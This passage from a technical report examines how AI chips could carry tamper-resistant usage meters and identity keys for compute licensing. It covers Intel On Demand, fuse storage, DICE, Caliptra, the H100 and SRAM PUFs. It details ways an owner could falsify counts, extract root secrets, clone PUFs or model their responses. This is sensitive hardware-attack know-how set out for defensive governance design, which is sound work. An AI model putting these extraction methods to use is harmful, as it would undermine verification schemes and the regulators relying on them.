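4. The requester asks for measurements. The processor returns a SHA-384 hash of the memory that holds its license records and another of the memory that holds its meter data. If the requester has asked for a signature and supplied a new nonce, the processor signs the reply.

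The requester then reads the meter data, hashes it and compares the result with the signed hash. If the owner has changed even one counter in transit, the hashes will differ. If the requester does not ask for a signature in step 4, the owner can change a counter and replace the hash to match.

Set beside the model report, Intel's system has most of the fields:

| Model report | Intel On Demand |
|---|---|
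| Device ID | PPIN |
| Work counter | A counter for each metered feature |
| Running time | Master reference counter |
| Firmware measurement | None in the documented measurements, which cover only license and meter data |
| Nonce | In the SPDM messages |
| Hash of previous report | None |
| Signature | ECDSA P-384, through SPDM |

With Intel's algorithms, the model report would still take only 244 bytes: 8 each for the ID and the work counter, 4 for the running time, 48 for each of the two hashes, 32 for an SPDM nonce and 96 for the signature. A thousand chips would produce less than a quarter of a megabyte per reporting round, which an isolated data center could send out on almost any storage device.

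Intel's signed figures can be out of date because the processor updates the meter certificate only every eight hours, as the Intel engineer David Box (2024) explained. Box added a way for Linux users to read the current values, which Intel's tool labels "unattested". An AI chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second completes about 4.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> cycles in eight hours, or 5% of Petrie's example license. A chip that saved its count on this schedule would also have to save it when the power failed. Otherwise an owner could cut the power every seven hours and the stored count would never rise.

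Linux users also had trouble getting the signature. In January 2024, Box's *platform/x86/intel/sdsi* proposed adding SPDM messages to the Linux driver, which the operating system uses to communicate with On Demand. That May, Järvinen (2024) was still asking for corrections to a second version. A June 2025 copy of the driver, *Intel On Demand (Software Defined Silicon) driver*, can read the meter certificate but has no attestation command. Intel's documentation assigns the requester's role to the "Platform Root of Trust", a security component in the server. For compute licensing, the authorizer would have to be the requester, with the owner passing the messages along.

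### A system built for billing

Intel On Demand shows that a large manufacturer can ship processors that accept licenses issued for one specific chip, keep a running-time counter and sign a hash of their usage data. It does not show how well such a system would resist a determined state or company, because customers who cheated would have saved only a fee and risked a dispute with a supplier they depended on. Lenovo's instructions also make it optional to upload a report of the processor's licenses after activation, whereas a regulator would have to require it.

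The program did not last. Intel archived the program's public repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and had already removed most of the related pages from its website. Killian adds in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have On Demand.

Intel said little publicly about why it ended its pay-as-you-go chip licensing, so the reasons given here are the press's interpretations. TechSpot wrote that Intel appears to have accepted that the idea was widely unpopular. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, critics felt that Intel was asking customers to pay twice for circuits already in the processor, and it is unclear whether the service ever caught on. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* also cites cloud companies' refusal to pay for such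 features. HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) had raised a possible backlash when the processors came out.

None of these accounts mentions a security failure. Killian hopes that someone will find a way to unlock the features once Intel stops supporting them, which suggests that he did not know of one. But if few customers used the service, few people had much reason to attack it, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that it was secure.

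### A valid signature on a wrong number

A valid signature shows which key signed a report and, if that key has never left the chip, which chip signed it. It does not show that the chip counted usage correctly. Intel's signature, for example, covers a hash of the memory where the meter data is stored, so it confirms what number is in that memory but not how the number got there.

Suppose the owner of chip 12 tampers with the counting circuit after the 1 June report so that it counts only every second cycle. The work counter would then read 4.475 × 10<sup>15</sup> on 8 June instead of 4.95 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The device ID, firmware measurement, nonce, previous hash and signature would all be correct. The average of about 0.8 billion cycles a second would look like that of a chip that was idle half the time.

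The count can also be wrong without tampering. Approved firmware may contain a mistake, or the meter may not measure what the regulator cares about. For example, a chip can use as many clock cycles in a second of waiting for data as in a second of multiplying matrices. To find such errors, the authorizer needs evidence from outside the report, such as the building's electricity use or a physical examination of the chip.

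## Keys written into the chip at manufacture

To sign a usage report, a chip needs a private key that survives power cuts and that its owner can neither read nor replace. The factory usually starts by writing a random number, called the root secret, permanently into the chip. The chip computes its other keys from this number each time it starts.

### Fuses and antifuses

Chip makers keep root secrets in one-time programmable memory, which consists of elements that change permanently under a high enough current or voltage. An eFuse starts as a thin conducting strip of metal or polysilicon, and a burst of current breaks it. An antifuse starts out insulating, and according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Benefits of Antifuse OTP*, a high voltage breaks down the thin gate of a transistor and leaves a short circuit.

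Each fuse holds one bit, so a 512-bit secret takes 512 fuses. Existing AI chips probably have few fuses to spare, so a manufacturer would have to plan for a secret this long when designing the chip.

eFuses are easier to read under a microscope. PUFsecurity, a company that sells security components for chips, writes that a blown eFuse leaves a visible trace in the circuit, while a programmed antifuse leaves none on the surface. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but a talk at the DEF CON security conference supports what it says about eFuses. In InfoconDB's *Nano-Enigma*, the speakers describe reading an encryption key from eFuses with an electron microscope.

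In January 2025, *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* reported that experts with specialized equipment had read the contents of antifuses. This contradicts an earlier industry claim, in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Growing Need for OTP*, that no passive or invasive method could do so. The security company IOActive (2025) thinks that similar techniques would probably work on other chips with antifuse memory. The H100 has much finer circuits than the 40-nanometer chips in that work, so the result does not show how hard its fuses would be to read.

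Manufacturers can also encrypt the data stored in the fuses. SemiWiki describes a Synopsys product that combines antifuse memory with an encryption circuit and a key that a physically unclonable function regenerates each time the chip powers up.

### Injecting a secret or generating it on the chip

The factory can generate a secret outside the chip and inject it. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer for handling keys, generates a random number, and test equipment burns it into the chip's fuses. The manufacturer can thoroughly test one source of randomness and use it for the whole product line.

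The drawback is that the secret exists outside the chip, at least briefly. Anyone who runs the module or the test equipment, or who has tapped the connection between them, could keep a copy. The manufacturer might also keep a database of keys on purpose. An owner who bribed someone with access to such a database could get ten thousand keys in one file without leaving a mark on any chip, whereas stealing the keys from the chips themselves would mean opening every one.

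Alternatively, the chip can generate the secret itself. A circuit turns electrical noise into random bits, the chip stores them in its fuses, and only the public key leaves the chip. Nobody should then have a copy of the secret. But the chip's designers could have built in a hidden way to read it, or the factory could read the fuses before it closes the test connections. The authorizer cannot tell from the public key how the secret was made, so it has to rely on audits of the design and the factory.

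CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source security block for data center chips, allows both methods and a combination of the two:

| Method | Who could keep a copy | What could weaken a whole product line |
|---|---|---|
| Injected from outside | Anyone who runs or taps the factory's key equipment | A stolen database, or one value sent to many chips |
| Generated on the chip | Nobody, unless the design or the test access offers a way out | A poor random number generator in every chip |
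| Combined | Only someone who has both values | Failure of both sources at once |

Combining a random value generated on the chip with one supplied from outside gives the best protection, provided the chip mixes the two properly. If the chip's random number generator is faulty, the outside value still keeps each chip's secret different. If the factory keeps a copy of the outside value, it still lacks the value generated on the chip.

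Caliptra adds a safeguard to all three. It treats the number in the fuses, called the seed, as encrypted data. When the chip starts, the hardware decrypts the seed with a built-in obfuscation key to produce the root secret. A thief with a copy of the factory's seeds therefore needs the obfuscation key too. But a whole class of chips shares the same key, so one leak removes the safeguard from all of them.

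### Deriving working keys from the root secret

A chip should use its root secret as little as possible, because every piece of firmware that handles the secret could leak it. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, has a scheme for this called the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE. The engine is a small piece of hardware or code that runs before any other firmware. As described in Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), it works as follows:

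1. The chip resets, and only the engine can read the root secret *U*.
2. The engine computes the hash of the first piece of firmware, *F*<sub>0</sub>.
3. It combines *U* with this hash to produce a new secret, *C*<sub>0</sub>.
4. It blocks access to *U* and erases any traces of it from memory.
5. It starts *F*<sub>0</sub> and hands over *C*<sub>0</sub>.

For step 3, the standard leaves the method to the manufacturer, but notes that a keyed hash, known as HMAC, protects the root secret better than an ordinary one. A keyed hash takes a secret as well as a message. Nobody can compute the result without the secret, and the result does not reveal the secret. With HMAC, the engine computes

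*C*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*U*, Hash(*F*<sub>0</sub>))

The firmware can then do the same for the next layer. If *F*<sub>1</sub> is the firmware that runs the meter and signs usage reports, *F*<sub>0</sub> gives it the secret

*C*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*C*<sub>0</sub>, Hash(*F*<sub>1</sub>))

and *F*<sub>1</sub> computes its signing key from *C*<sub>1</sub>. The same firmware on the same chip always gets the same key, so the chip does not have to store the key anywhere.

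Here are some invented values for one chip, with only the first four characters of each:

| | Hash of *F*<sub>0</sub> | *C*<sub>0</sub> | Hash of *F*<sub>1</sub> | *C*<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware | 31b8… | 6e02… | a9d4… | c75f… |
| Owner alters *F*<sub>1</sub> | 31b8… | 6e02… | f20c… | 18ab… |
| Manufacturer updates *F*<sub>0</sub> | 84d6… | d931… | a9d4… | 50e7… |

In the second row, the owner has changed the meter code to count only half the cycles. Changing even one bit of *F*<sub>1</sub> produces a completely different hash, and so a different *C*<sub>1</sub> and signing key. The altered firmware can still sign reports, but not with the approved version's key. Layer 0 can also certify each new key together with the hash of the firmware that received it, so the authorizer would see f20c… instead of the expected a9d4….

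### What an update can repair

Suppose instead that the approved version of *F*<sub>1</sub> has a bug that lets the owner read *C*<sub>1</sub> and use it to sign false reports on a laptop. The manufacturer releases a fixed version, *F*<sub>1</sub>′. The chip computes a new secret from *C*<sub>0</sub> and the hash of *F*<sub>1</sub>′. The owner cannot compute this secret, because *C*<sub>1</sub> does not reveal *C*<sub>0</sub>. Patching the code thus automatically "re-keys" the device, as Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* puts it. The authorizer must also stop accepting reports from the old version, since the stolen key still works for that version.

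If the owner has *C*<sub>0</sub>, updating *F*<sub>1</sub> is useless because the owner can hash the new firmware file and compute the new *C*<sub>1</sub> just as the chip does. The manufacturer has to update *F*<sub>0</sub> instead. If the owner has *U*, no update helps. Nobody can change *U* in the fuses, so the owner can repeat the whole calculation for any firmware the manufacturer releases.

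| What leaks | What the thief can compute | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| *C*<sub>1</sub> | The keys of one version of *F*<sub>1</sub> | An update to *F*<sub>1</sub> |
| *C*<sub>0</sub> | The keys of every version of *F*<sub>1</sub> that runs on the current *F*<sub>0</sub> | An update to *F*<sub>0</sub> |
| *U* | Every key that the chip derives from *U* and its firmware | Nothing |

The scheme cannot detect changes to the engine, because the engine does not measure its own code. The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers make the engine updatable. If an owner managed to install an altered engine, it could copy out *U* and still produce the same *C*<sub>0</sub>. An engine that nobody can change after manufacture is safer when the chip's owner is the adversary, although the manufacturer then cannot fix mistakes in it.

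### Caliptra in detail

Caliptra combines these parts in a design that anyone can inspect. It is a root of trust, the part of a chip that the rest of its security depends on, and chip makers are meant to build it unmodified into their processors, AI accelerators and other data center chips. Its backers include Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware group that maintains the project, released the hardware code for the current specification, revision 2.1, in October 2025. Version 2.2 is in development. PUFsecurity (2026), which supplies components for Caliptra, says that ASPEED already uses Caliptra in products for managing servers.

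A Caliptra chip derives a chain of keys, each of which certifies the next:

| Key | What goes into it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity (IDevID) | The root secret | Never |
| Locally significant device identity (LDevID) | The above and the field entropy, random bits added after delivery | When the owner adds new field entropy |
| First firmware key | The above, the hash of the first firmware and the chip's security state | When any of these changes |
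| Runtime firmware key | The above and the hash of the main firmware | When any of these changes |

The IDevID is the right device identity key for licensing because it does not depend on updatable firmware, so the authorizer can recognize a chip before and after an update. The hardware keeps the key in a "key vault", and the chip's permanent startup code uses it only through a handle and cannot read it. The hardware also erases the decrypted root secret immediately after using it.

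The specification gives the seed's length as 384 bits where it lists the ways to generate a seed, but as 512 bits in the manufacturing steps. The fuse list that CHIPS Alliance publishes with the startup code also has 512 bits. A seed of either length is far too long for anyone to guess.

### Field entropy

Because the IDevID never changes, a thief who copies the root secret at the factory can impersonate the chip for the chip's whole life. Caliptra counters this with field entropy, up to 256 additional random bits that the buyer has the chip burn into its fuses after delivery. At the next reset the chip has a new LDevID, which the thief cannot compute without these bits. The buyer registers the new LDevID and then refuses any other LDevID for that chip, even one that the IDevID has certified.

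According to CHIPS Alliance, this works only if the thief cannot impersonate the chip while the buyer is registering it and cannot read the new fuses afterwards. There are also only two 128-bit slots, so a second-hand buyer may find both used.

Caliptra's designers had in mind an honest buyer worried about thieves in the supply chain, whereas a compute licensing scheme must guard against the buyer. An owner who gets the root secret from a corrupt factory employee and knows the field entropy can compute the LDevID. Adding field entropy would help an authorizer only if the owner never learned the added bits, for example because an inspector supervised the step and the chip generated the bits itself.

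Microsoft engineers have proposed another way to refresh a Caliptra identity, in a talk listed for an October 2026 conference (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). The chip would generate new certificate chains from its internal secrets without needing many more fuses. This would help after a theft only if the new identity includes a secret that the thief does not already have.

### Life-cycle states and the debug lock

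Engineers need a debug port to test a new chip. It gives access to the chip's internal state, which is exactly what an owner looking for keys would want. Caliptra therefore ties debug access to a life-cycle state recorded in fuses, so a chip can move forward through the states but never back. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes these states:

| State | What happens | Debug access to Caliptra's processor |
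|---|---|---|
| Raw | The chip is blank | No |
| Test unlocked | The factory tests the chip and burns in the passwords for later states | Yes |
| Test locked | The factory closes access between tests | No |
| Manufacturing | The factory burns in the seed, locks it and has the IDevID certified | Only after an unlock |
| Production | The chip is in use, and the buyer can add field entropy | Only after an unlock |
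| Production end | The chip has reached the end of its working life and is out of regular use | No |
| Return for repair | The manufacturer examines a failed chip | Yes |
| Scrap | The chip erases the secrets in its fuses | No |

To protect the seed, the factory first runs the tests that need the widest access, while the chip has no seed to steal. After burning the seed into a group of fuses, the factory writes a checksum to the same group, which locks the fuses against further changes.

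Unlocking the debug port on a production chip requires a signature that matches one of the public keys in the chip's fuses. Before the port opens, Caliptra clears the key vault and replaces the root secret with a debug value that is the same on every chip. The port therefore does not expose the chip's identity, and a chip being debugged cannot sign with its normal identity key. Caliptra also uses the security state to derive the first firmware key and records that state in the key's certificate, so a verifier can see whether debugging was possible. The chip returns to normal only after a full power-off and restart.

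A chip can enter the scrap state from any other state without a password. An owner can therefore destroy a chip's identity at any time, which would be a nuisance for an authorizer trying to keep track of chips. However, the owner cannot give the chip another identity that the manufacturer has certified.

These protections cover the ports and the firmware. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that involve opening the package, although the specification advises chip makers to shield the fuses against them. Caliptra also leaves the rules for factory security to the manufacturer. A chip maker that adopts Caliptra still has to address both problems, which are among the most important for licensing.

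### Nvidia's H100 and later chips

The H100 has a similar key hierarchy, but Nvidia has published little about it. The fullest independent account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM and Ohio State University. They studied the H100's confidential computing mode, which shields a customer's data from the machine's operator. They observed the traffic between Nvidia's software and a real H100 and compared it with Nvidia's patents, white paper and public talks.

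In their account, the factory burns a unique device identity key into each H100's fuses, and only SEC2, a small security processor on the chip, can read it. The chip derives a separate attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It certifies the attestation key with the identity key, then uses the attestation key to sign its attestation reports. This scheme resembles DICE, so an H100 with different measured firmware should have a different attestation key.

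Some of this is inference. In Nvidia's patents, SEC2 performs attestation, but the company's engineers said in a talk that another processor on the chip, the Foundation Security Processor, does it. Gu and colleagues think Nvidia moved attestation from one to the other as the design evolved, and argue that the difference does not matter for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. It is also unclear from their description whether the fuses hold the identity key itself or a root secret from which the chip computes it.

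For Blackwell, the generation after the H100, they found signs in Nvidia's driver that SEC2 can also start the processor that manages the rest of the chip. This suggests Nvidia is concentrating more of its early security checks in SEC2. It doesn't show whether Nvidia injects the keys or has each chip generate its own, or whether any copies remain at the factory. An authorizer would want to know both, and Nvidia could settle these questions by opening its process to an outside auditor.

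Nvidia's threat model, like Caliptra's, excludes attackers who open the package to probe the chip. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks are difficult on modern chips and likely to ruin them. That is less reassuring for an authorizer whose adversary owns thousands of H100s than for a bank that rents one in the cloud.

### Why chips must not share a secret

Giving every chip of a model the same key would be simpler for the manufacturer, but the authorizer could then tell only which model a report came from, not which chip. An owner who extracted the key from one chip could sign reports as any chip of that model, and the authorizer could not reject the stolen key without also rejecting honest owners' chips.

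Computing each secret from a master key and the chip's serial number is only a little better. Each chip would have a different secret, but anyone who stole the master key could recompute them all from a list of serial numbers. The Trusted Computing Group requires root secrets to be statistically unique and uncorrelated. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to generate each secret as an independent random number.

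The random numbers also have to be good. Suppose a fault in the on-chip generator leaves only 32 of a secret's 512 bits unpredictable. There are then 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible secrets. Someone who knew about the fault and how the chip derives its keys could try each possibility and compare the resulting public key with the one in a chip's certificate. At 100,000 tries a second, this would take at most 12 hours, and the thief would not need to touch the chip. In a line of a million chips, about 116 pairs would also share a secret by accident:

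(10<sup>6</sup>)<sup>2</sup> ÷ (2 × 2<sup>32</sup>) ≈ 116

Something similar happened with security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their collaborators announced a flaw called ROCA. Infineon's chips generated their own keys for RSA, a signature and encryption method whose security depends on two large secret prime numbers. To save time, the company's software chose primes with a particular structure, which left far too few possibilities. An attacker could work out the private key from the public key alone. The researchers estimated that this would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing for a 2,048-bit key, a common length at the time.

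The flaw had existed for at least five years and affected identity cards, security tokens and the security chips in many laptops. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards. The chips had passed security certification. Generating keys on the chip normally keeps them safe from the factory, but it did not protect them from this flaw.

Estonia could repair its cards because the cards could generate new keys by a different method. An AI chip with a predictable root secret in its fuses would be harder to fix, because every key computed from that secret alone would also be predictable. If the secret were good and the only fault were in how the chip turned it into a signing key, the manufacturer might be able to change the method and certify the new keys, provided the faulty code could be replaced.

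## Deriving a key from manufacturing variation

A chip can also compute its root secret each time it starts, instead of storing it. No two transistors are manufactured exactly alike, and a physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns these small differences into a number. The chip measures the differences at each start and derives the secret from the result. Researchers have proposed more than 40 kinds of PUF, according to Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*. The most popular kind uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory that nearly every processor already contains.

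An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of two small circuits. When the power comes on, the loop settles at 0 or 1. The two circuits have the same design, but one usually has a slightly stronger transistor, which tips the cell to the same value nearly every time. A thousand cells therefore produce a thousand-bit pattern particular to the chip. Even the manufacturer cannot reproduce such a pattern on purpose, as Rührmair and Holcomb (2014) explain in *PUFs at a Glance*.

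### Variation between chips and noise within one chip

To compare two patterns, engineers count the positions at which they differ and divide by the total. The patterns 01101001 and 01111000 differ at two of eight positions, or 25%. Ideally, two readings from the same chip are identical, while readings from different chips differ at 50% of positions, as two series of coin tosses would.

In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) switched 16 small Arduino boards on and off for two years, about 11 million times each. At the start, readings from the same board differed in 2.49% of memory cells on average, and readings from different boards differed in 46.8%.

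The boards differed from one another at fewer than 50% of positions because 62.7% of their bits were 1s. Two unrelated patterns with that share of 1s would differ at 2 × 0.627 × 0.373 = 46.8% of positions, which is what Wang and colleagues measured. So the boards were no more alike than unrelated patterns with the same bias would be.

Temperature adds noise. Zeinzinger and colleagues tested 14 copies each of two closely related microcontrollers and compared every reading with a reference pattern recorded at 25 °C. The average share of bits that differed was as follows:

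| Microcontroller | 10 °C | 25 °C | 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| STM32F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

The worst single reading differed at 11.4% of positions. Noise rises as the memory gets hotter or colder than it was when the factory took the reference. Earlier work reviewed in *PUF for the Commons* (Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch, 2023) found that noise grew from 6% to 10% at −40 °C and +80 °C. The difference between the two microcontrollers surprised Zeinzinger and colleagues, who could not explain it. A manufacturer evidently has to test its own memory rather than rely on figures for a similar product.

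Ageing slowly weakens a cell's tendency to power up to its preferred value. While a cell holds that value, one of its stronger transistors is switched on, and long use makes that transistor harder to switch on. The two halves become more evenly matched, so noise more often determines the value at power-up. On the Arduino boards, the average difference from the first reading grew from 2.49% to 2.97% in two years. An earlier test, which used high temperature and voltage to speed up ageing, had suggested a rise from 5.3% to 7.2% over the same period. Wang and colleagues conclude that such tests exaggerate the problem. They worked for Intrinsic ID, a company that sells SRAM PUFs. Their boards also sat at room temperature, whereas an AI chip may run hot for months.

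A chip can counteract ageing by filling its memory cells with the opposite of their startup pattern, which strengthens each cell's original preference. It has to overwrite the pattern after use anyway, so that other software can't read it. Producing the pattern again requires cutting power to the memory, which an ordinary reset often doesn't do. Kietzmann and colleagues found traces of old data after interruptions shorter than 3 milliseconds, and using that data as the startup pattern would produce the wrong key.

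### Enrollment and reconstruction

A signing key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to remove all the noise. It does this with helper data, which it computes once at the factory and keeps in permanent storage. The following example shows the method for a single key bit protected by seven cells. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two bit strings position by position, writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match.

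Enrollment, at the factory:

1. The chip powers up and reads the seven cells: *w* = 0110100.
2. It picks a random key bit, say 1, and repeats it seven times: *c* = 1111111.
3. It computes the helper data *h* = *w* ⊕ *c* = 1001011, stores *h*, and erases *w* and the key bit.

Reconstruction, at every later start:

1. The chip reads the cells again. Noise has flipped the fourth one: *w*′ = 0111100.
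2. It computes *w*′ ⊕ *h* = 1110111.
3. It takes a majority vote. Six of the seven bits are 1, so the key bit is 1.

This works because *w*′ ⊕ *h* = *c* ⊕ (*w* ⊕ *w*′). The chip gets back the repeated key bit with an error wherever a cell has changed, and an error-correcting code can repair these errors. Repetition is the simplest such code. *On Error Correction for Physical Unclonable Functions* (Puchinger, Müelich et al., 2015) describes a version in which the chip recovers the original reading *w* and hashes it to produce the key.

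The general name for such a scheme is a fuzzy extractor. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008) define it in *Fuzzy Extractors* as a pair of procedures:

Generate(*w*) = (*R*, *P*)

Reproduce(*w*′, *P*) = *R*, whenever *w*′ is close enough to *w*

*R* is the key and *P* is the helper data. The definition also requires *R* to look almost perfectly random to someone who knows *P*, provided *w* was unpredictable enough.

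### How much error correction is enough

Suppose each cell has a 10% chance of differing from its enrolled value. A majority vote over seven cells fails if four or more of them are wrong, which happens with probability

35 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9<sup>3</sup> + 21 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 7 × 0.1<sup>6</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.0027

A chip must get every bit right to rebuild a 256-bit key. With an error rate of 0.27% per key bit, the chance of that is (1 − 0.0027)<sup>256</sup>, or about 50%, so the chip would fail to rebuild its key on about half of its startups.

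With 15 cells per bit, the error rate falls to about 0.0034% per key bit, and the key fails at about 0.9% of starts. If an owner restarted 10,000 chips after a power cut, about 86 would start without their keys. The same chips might fail again on the next attempt, because noise is concentrated in a minority of cells. On the Arduino boards, about 86% of cells gave the same value in 1,000 consecutive power-ups. A chip with a cluster of unstable cells would fail far more often than average.

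Such failures would complicate licensing because a chip without its key cannot sign, and the authorizer cannot tell it from a smuggled chip. If 86 in 10,000 legitimate chips fail at every restart, an owner who has sold 50 chips abroad could plausibly claim that those chips had failed too.

Practical designs therefore combine repetition with a stronger code. Puchinger and colleagues describe an earlier two-layer design. A BCH code, a widely used type of error-correcting code, turns 174 secret bits into 318. The chip then protects each of the 318 bits with seven cells, for a total of 2,226. Even if 14% of cells are wrong, a majority vote within each group of seven leaves only about 0.9% of the bits wrong, or three in 318 on average, and the BCH code can correct up to 17.

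| Design | Cells | Assumed cell error | Chance that the key fails at a start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key, 7 cells per bit | 1,792 | 10% | About 1 in 2 |
| 256-bit key, 15 cells per bit | 3,840 | 10% | About 1 in 116 |
| 128-bit key, BCH code and 7 cells per bit | 2,226 | 14% | About 1 in a billion |

At a failure rate of one in a billion, an owner could restart 10,000 chips every day for 100 years and probably not see a failure. Puchinger and colleagues then propose a code that needs only 2,048 cells.

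Another approach is to use only the steadier cells. In *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor*, a 2025 paper on low-power sensors, selecting cells during enrollment cut the share of flipped bits to 1% at room temperature and 1.33% at 40–80 °C. A simple code that corrects a single error was then enough. The rate was 1.67% after five hours of ageing, but that is a very short test for a chip that has to work for years. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) reports fewer errors from selecting cells than from averaging repeated readings at enrollment. The drawback is that the factory has to test every chip and record which cells to use.

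Whichever error-correcting code the manufacturer uses, it has to allow for the worst conditions the chip will be used in. Zeinzinger and colleagues built a fuzzy extractor that tolerated 5 wrong bits in 128. It worked at 25 °C, the temperature at which they had enrolled the chips, but failed at 10 °C and 50 °C. Raising the tolerance to 8 bits solved the problem, but the unusual method they were testing then needed 1,600 kilobytes of helper data, up from 81. They recommend conventional codes instead.

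### What helper data can reveal

The chip does not have to keep its helper data secret, but the data does narrow down the possible cell values. In the example with seven cells, someone who reads *h* = 1001011 knows that the cells read 0110100 if the key bit is 1 and 1001011 if it is 0, so only one bit is unknown instead of seven. In the BCH design, an attacker who knows the helper data still faces up to 2<sup>174</sup> possible patterns for the 2,226 cells, which is far too many to try.

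The real danger is bias. If the cells favor 1, then 1001011, which has four 1s, is a likelier reading than 0110100, which has three, and the key bit is probably 0. For cells that settle at 1 with probability 62.7%, as on the Arduino boards, an attacker who always picks the likelier reading gets 76% of key bits right with seven cells per bit and 85% with fifteen:

| Cells per key bit | Key bits guessed correctly | Chance that the best guess at a 256-bit key is right |
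|---|---|---|
| 7 | 76% | 1 in 2<sup>101</sup> |
| 15 | 85% | 1 in 2<sup>62</sup> |

Adding cells makes the key more reliable but easier to guess, and a key that can be found in 2<sup>62</sup> guesses is not secure enough against a state. Designers can correct for bias before computing the helper data, and Wang and colleagues write that current methods work for cells that settle one way up to 75% of the time.

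Bias can also occur at particular memory positions. Kietzmann and colleagues read the memory of 708 identical boards that had been in use for years at a French research network. Overall, 50.8% of the bits were 1, which is close to ideal. But when they compared the same position across all the boards, the share of 1s clustered around 40% at some positions and 60% at others, probably because of the memory's physical layout. A correction that only balances the overall number of 1s and 0s would not remove this bias. An owner with thousands of chips of one model could measure it and use it to guess the values of another chip's cells. Kietzmann and colleagues still derived keys with more than 128 bits of security by using enough memory.

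Dodis and colleagues do not analyze attackers who alter the helper data or devices that enroll repeatedly and release new helper data each time. A chip's owner could attempt both. The manufacturer should therefore disable further enrollment after the first and store the helper data where nobody can change it. Fuses would work, but the BCH design needs 2,226 bits of helper data, more than four times the 512 bits needed to store a root secret directly.

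### PUFs with many challenges

An SRAM PUF produces a single response, its startup pattern, which stays inside the chip. Other PUFs take an input, called a challenge, and return a response that depends on both the challenge and the chip. Researchers call PUFs with one response "weak" and those with many "strong", but these terms refer to the number of challenges, not to how hard the PUF is to break.

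The best-known strong PUF is the arbiter PUF. Two electrical signals race through a series of stages, and each bit of the challenge sets their paths through one stage. The response is 0 or 1, depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 stages there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible challenges, too many for anyone to record every response.

Rührmair and Holcomb describe how a bank could use such a PUF in its cards. Before issuing a card, the bank records the card's responses to many random challenges. Later it sends the card a few of these challenges, checks the responses against its records, and deletes the challenges it used. An authorizer could do the same with AI chips, and the chips would not need any cryptography.

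The responses follow patterns that software can learn. In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) trained machine-learning models on recorded challenges and responses. The models could predict the responses of standard arbiter PUFs of essentially any size, and of several more complicated designs up to a certain size. A follow-up, *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, points out that anyone with such a model can copy it freely and use it to impersonate the PUF. An emulated chip could use the same method to claim a compute license.

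Georg Becker, a cryptography researcher, reported in a talk that he had modeled a commercial PUF tag and that the test software accepted his software clone as genuine. His model predicted 85.8% of responses correctly. The tag itself repeated its responses only 87.5% of the time, so a verifier that allowed for the tag's noise also had to accept the model's errors.

Designers responded by combining the outputs of several arbiter PUFs, a design known as the XOR arbiter PUF. This made modeling much harder at first, but *Noise-Resilient Neural Network-Based Adversarial Attack Modeling for XOR Physical Unclonable Functions* reports 96–99% accuracy on large versions. The newer interpose PUF was claimed to be secure in 2018, but a modeling attack followed. Researchers are still trying to establish how far such designs can be trusted, as in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs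 Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026).

SRAM PUFs mostly avoid this problem because the owner does not see a series of responses to learn from. They also suit licensing better. A chip can derive an ordinary signing key from its startup pattern, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. With an arbiter PUF, the authorizer would have to guard a secret list of responses for every chip and use up part of it with each check.

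### Cloning an SRAM PUF

The word "unclonable" is an overstatement. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made a physical clone of an SRAM PUF they had built as a test case, and the clone produced the same response as the original. They concluded that SRAM is not well suited to use as a PUF. Rührmair and Holcomb explain that a clone only has to give the same response as the original, not match it in every detail, and an SRAM PUF has only one response.

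*Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) reports that ordinary equipment for analyzing failed chips was enough to recover the full response of an SRAM PUF, the most common type of PUF. It concludes that SRAM PUFs are only marginally more secure than conventional key storage.

Finer circuits may have made physical cloning harder since then. Petrie notes that most common tools for editing circuits are too coarse for AI chips, which are made with processes below 7 nanometers. But a cheating owner doesn't need a physical clone. After reading the startup pattern and the helper data, the owner can compute the signing key on a laptop and use it to sign usage reports.

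Kietzmann and colleagues judge that SRAM PUFs withstand "moderate attack scenarios" and greatly improve the security of cheap connected devices. A PUF is an improvement for a sensor that would otherwise have no protected storage, but an AI chip's owner possesses the hardware and has far more money to spend on attacking it.

### Enclosures that act as a PUF

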